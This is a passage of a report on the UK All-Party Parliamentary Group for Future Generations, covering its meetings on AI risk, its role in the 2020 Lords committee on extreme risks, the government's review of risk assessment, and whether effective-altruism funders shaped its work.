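| | Call for a Lords committee on risk | Succeeded in April 2020 |
| | Paper on British risk management | February 2021 |
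| | Hilton's contribution to the report *Future Proof* | June 2021 |
| Other subjects | Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill | 2019–22 |
| | Inquiry into long-term policymaking | From 2019, unpublished |
| | Future generations policy in Scotland | 2020–21 |
| | Foresight work with Ukraine's parliament | From 2022 |

### Meetings and plans on AI

The founders had AI in mind from the start. At the launch in January 2018, Lord Rees listed biological, cyber and AI risks as the technological dangers to worry about, according to Hanton, a co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, who attended. In a Huffington Post passage that CSER reproduced, the students wrote that the group would focus on "extreme technological risks". They then organised a series of meetings on managing such risks. The first, on 5 June 2018, covered threats to infrastructure, including cyber-attacks, and the second covered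 AI.

The group and the APPG on Artificial Intelligence jointly hosted the AI meeting in the House of Commons on 19 July 2018, and Lord Rees chaired it. The group's own write-up, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, gives the year as 2017, three months before the group existed. CSER says the meeting was on a Thursday, which fits 2018, and the group's list of past events also supports 2018.

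The four speakers disagreed about the main danger from AI. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former deputy chief technology officer at the White House, expected AI to remain a set of narrow systems, each good at one task. He did not expect an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve beyond human control. He worried more that people would build systems too complex to understand or secure, and would use AI to attack and oppress one another. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath also doubted that an explosion would happen, because computation needs time, space and energy. Her main concern was inequality, and she wanted companies to stay liable for their AI products even when they could not predict what the products would do.

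Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that a general AI superior to humans could well emerge within a few decades. He asked policymakers to work on keeping such systems under human control, preventing an arms race, and determining whether digital minds might deserve moral protection. Shahar Avin of CSER thought governments would struggle to control algorithms, because ideas spread, but could more easily control the hardware that runs them, since some countries have far more of it than others. The obstacle was that governments knew very little about how people used that hardware.

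The chair and two of the four speakers came from institutions that study existential risk. But MPs and peers first heard two well-qualified critics argue against Bostrom's fears, so the meeting was poorly suited to promoting a single view of AI.

AI came up again, as one of the technologies changing warfare, at a meeting on drones on 11 June 2019, three months after Hilton and Baylon took over. The APPG for Drones and the APPG for International Security co-hosted it, according to Baylon, Hilton and Gupta's *Drones, Swarming and the Future of Warfare*. CSER's *APPG for Future Generations* (2019) summarises the talks. David Hambling, a journalist, described prototype drones that used deep learning to tell swimmers from sharks with 90% reliability, compared with 20% for a human operator. He said one person could control thousands of drones in a swarm. Sebastian Brixey-Williams of BASIC, a think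 tank on nuclear disarmament, asked whether states might agree not to let naval drones autonomously trail nuclear submarines.

The public events page of the APPG for Future Generations stops in September 2019, so it omits most of the events the paid staff organised. The staff counted 11 events in the fifteen months to May 2020 and 13 in the next thirteen months. For the later period, Brian and Hilton mention sessions of the inquiry into long-term policymaking, "Recess Reading" events and the launches of two papers on risk, but nothing specifically on AI. AI could also have come up at the group's closed events for parliamentarians.

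Parliamentary questions are unlikely to fill the gap, because the staff said they rarely submitted any. A reader can still search Hansard, the official record of debates, for the officers' names with "artificial intelligence". A result would show that the member was interested in AI, but not that the group had prompted the question. The nearest example in the staff's report is a May 2021 speech by Wera Hobhouse, which they partly drafted. She spoke of "risks from future technologies" alongside climate change, nuclear proliferation and pandemics.

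According to a University of Cambridge case study, the group also advised civil servants at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport during this period. The department shared responsibility for AI policy at the time, but the case study does not give the subject of the advice.

The group sought money for a larger programme on AI, but the programme probably never went ahead. Founders Pledge reported that, if donors gave more, the group would like to study the risks of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), the cyber security of AI systems, and lethal autonomous weapons, all subjects that suited Baylon's background. The group's list of publications contains no paper on these subjects, and Hilton mentions no such work in his account of Baylon's time in charge. The only event he records since the group's return is the one with Ukrainian parliamentarians in December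 2025. The group's home page that month described its work in general terms and advertised no programme on AI. However, the website is weak evidence about recent work, because its events page was six years out of date.

### The APPG on Artificial Intelligence

The APPG on Artificial Intelligence, the group's joint host from 2018, is a separate body with its own entry in the Register. It began in January 2017, nine months before the Future Generations group, and its secretariat is the Big Innovation Centre, a think tank.

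APPG AI meets regularly on AI and little else. Its brochure (APPG AI, 2026) sets out an annual programme of at least six evidence sessions and four advisory board meetings. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) gives a partial transcript of a two-hour session on the next wave of AI technologies, held in the House of Lords on 26 January 2026. The Big Innovation Centre's calendar lists at least six more sessions between March and November, on subjects including manufacturing, computer hardware and social mobility. That is more public meetings on AI in one year than the Future Generations group is known to have held in its history.

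The APPG on Artificial Intelligence spends much of its time on the economy, skills and Britain's AI industry, while the Future Generations group took up AI as one of several possible catastrophes. A reference in Parliament to "the AI APPG" almost certainly means the APPG on Artificial Intelligence, and the benefits in that group's entry are not evidence about who funded the Future Generations group.

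### The Lords committee and the review of risk assessment

The group's clearest success came in April 2020, when the House of Lords agreed to set up a year-long committee on how the country assesses and plans for risks. Lord Rees had called for it with the support of 16 other members of the group. The APPG for Future Generations reported that the committee was one of only three such committees created that year. It had a clerk and a select committee's powers, and the government had to respond to its report. The staff claimed that nobody else was calling for a general inquiry into risk management, because the pandemic had drawn attention to pandemics alone. Lord Rees's standing in the Lords must also have helped, and his influence is hard to separate from the staff's.

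Once the committee existed, its own members controlled it. Hilton gave evidence to the committee in a personal capacity in February 2021, and the committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that December. A reader would need to compare the report with Hilton's written evidence to trace the group's influence on any AI recommendations the committee made. Hilton, writing as weeatquince, says the government responded positively to many of the committee's suggestions.

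The staff had meanwhile pursued the same subject. For their paper on risk management, Hilton and Baylon interviewed twelve current and former civil servants, mostly in 2019, before the pandemic. Hilton later recalled that the paper said, among other things, that the government relied too much on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which he considers misleading, and looked only two years ahead. Neither problem is specific to AI, but both affect it. A government that looks only two years ahead can easily overlook a technology whose worst dangers may take longer to arrive.

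In November 2020, Cabinet Office staff told the secretariat by email that they would review the method behind the national risk assessment. The paper was formally launched in February 2021, and in March the government publicly promised "to review our approach to risk assessment" as part of a wider review of security policy. The deputy national security adviser also wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to that wider review. The launch cannot have caused the commitment made by email, which came first, though the secretariat's staff say officials had engaged with the paper itself.

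Founders Pledge says 32 parliamentarians attended that launch, "as well as civil servants". But the detailed list in the staff's report has 32 people in total, of whom 23 were parliamentarians (nine MPs and 14 peers) and nine were civil servants and parliamentary staff.

*Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, came out in June 2021. Hilton was one of several contributing authors, and the group held a launch event for parliamentarians. According to Brian and Hilton, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, based much of its resilience campaigning on ideas developed for the report. Any recommendations on AI in *Future Proof* are its authors' collective views, and Hilton's contribution does not make them the group's policy.

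### How much credit the staff claimed

The staff gave each success an attribution score, which was their share of the useful work done by outside organisations, and a counterfactual score, which was the probability that the change would not have happened without them. If five charities did equal amounts of work and the change needed all of them, each would score 20% for attribution but could score 100% on the counterfactual measure.

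In 2021, Brian and Hilton claimed an attribution score of 85% for the government's promise to review risk assessment. That score leaves out work inside government, so it doesn't mean they were responsible for 85% of the decision. Their counterfactual score was 67%. Before writing the paper, they would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at under 10%. They raised it to about a third because the government's ready agreement suggested it might already have been planning one.

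The 50% that weeatquince gave in December 2025 covers the Lords committee as well as the review, so it is not fully comparable with the earlier 85%. He kept the counterfactual score at 67% but lowered the impact from high to medium, with a question mark, because much of the government's work on risk is secret.

Hilton could see only modest changes. Judging by the public National Risk Register, the government now looks five years ahead for some risks and relies less on worst-case scenarios. It has appointed a head of resilience, but without statutory powers. In 2023 it promised to let outside experts challenge its confidential risk assessment, but Hilton found no sign that it had done so. In July 2025 a new government promised more outside scrutiny.

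Hilton wrote in December 2025 that the National Risk Register still left out very unlikely but very damaging events, and gave AI and super-volcanoes as examples. He also noted that the government funds AI safety research and discusses AI in its National Security Strategy and in a separate analysis of chronic risks. Ministers evidently took AI seriously by then, but the reform the group had worked on hardest had not put it in the public register.

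### The bill, Scotland, Ukraine and the inquiry

The government said in March 2020 that it could not support the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill as it stood, so the staff helped redesign it to appeal to a mostly Conservative Commons. In January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties met young supporters during a campaign week. Lord Bird introduced the new version that May, and Simon Fell took up a bill in the Commons in June. The staff acknowledged that private members' bills rarely become law, and Hilton does not list this one among the group's achievements.

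In Scotland, they helped Philippa Whitford draft a resolution that the SNP's conference passed in November 2020. The party then promised in its manifesto to pass a law requiring public bodies to consider the long term. The Scottish Government consulted on a bill in 2023 but did not introduce one. Sarah Boyack, a member of the Scottish Parliament, proposed her own bill, which Hilton thought unlikely to pass before the 2026 election.

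Baylon was responsible for the work on Ukraine. A cross-party foresight group formed in the Ukrainian parliament in May 2022. In 2023, after six months of workshops, it and the APPG published scenarios for Ukraine's reconstruction. Ukrainian MPs later came to Westminster to discuss the scenarios, with support from an American aid programme, according to Internews Ukraine's *Strengthening the Verkhovna Rada's foresight capacity*.

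A steering committee of five MPs and three peers oversaw the inquiry into long-term policymaking. Its witnesses included the economist Angus Deaton, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief and people who had once led the civil service. The inquiry took about a fifth of staff time in the first paid period and a tenth in the second, not counting its events. weeatquince says it reached a near-final draft that was never published. By December 2025 the draft was out of date, and Baylon planned to return to it within a few months.

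### Did funders buy influence?

Two criticisms of money in politics could apply to the group. The British news site openDemocracy, in *All-Party Parliamentary Groups: search the data*, counted more than £25 million given to APPGs by outside donors over four years. It argued that businesses gain "enormous influence in Parliament" when lobbying firms act as secretariats. The second criticism comes from critics of effective altruism, who say its donors have paid to shift British AI policy towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI already causes.

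openDemocracy's complaint fits the group only partly, because the group used charitable grants to hire its own staff and the Register named the large donors. The staff's own reply, in both impact reports, was that they gave non-partisan support and were not a lobby group.

As far as the record shows, they were non-partisan, working with Conservative, Labour, SNP and Liberal Democrat MPs. But they also drafted speeches and opinion articles for MPs, organised letters to ministers, contacted a minister's office before a debate and set themselves targets for changing government policy. Before the 2019 election, their campaigns included a letter from researchers at CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute to party leaders and the people drafting manifestos. Most people would call this lobbying, even though no party or company benefited. The University of Cambridge credited CSER's "research and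 lobbying activity" with results that included the creation of the group.

The funders paid for influence in Parliament in the sense that their grants employed people who tried to change policy and sometimes succeeded. The case that the funders chose what those people worked on is much weaker.

The group seems to have done less work on AI in the paid years than in the student years, though we would expect more if the funders had wanted it to promote their concerns about AI. The staff's breakdown of their time for 2020–21 has no category for AI. The largest item clearly related to extreme risks, the risk-management paper, took an eighth of their time, half as much as the bill. The staff sorted their time by project, so the time recorded for events or networking could include conversations about AI, but it would be hard to hide a serious campaign there.

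Hilton says the subjects followed the interests of the members and staff. His own interests were government decision-making, risk management and pandemics, and Baylon's were defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Hilton, writing as weeatquince, concedes that funders linked to effective altruism may for a while have paid for work that "did not closely match their interests", and that he should have warned them more clearly. His account is more believable because he wrote it partly for those funders, and this was awkward to admit to them. But he is only one former employee, and a funder's private emails or grant conditions could contradict him.

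Funders can also shape a group by choosing whom to pay, even if they give no instructions. Hilton came from effective altruism, so a grant-maker in the same movement could expect him to share many of its priorities. Funders can also shape a group by refusing money, as Hilton found when he sought funding for more policy research in January 2021. The group's later plan for work on AI was the closest it came to offering to work on a subject in return for donations, and there is no sign that any donor accepted.
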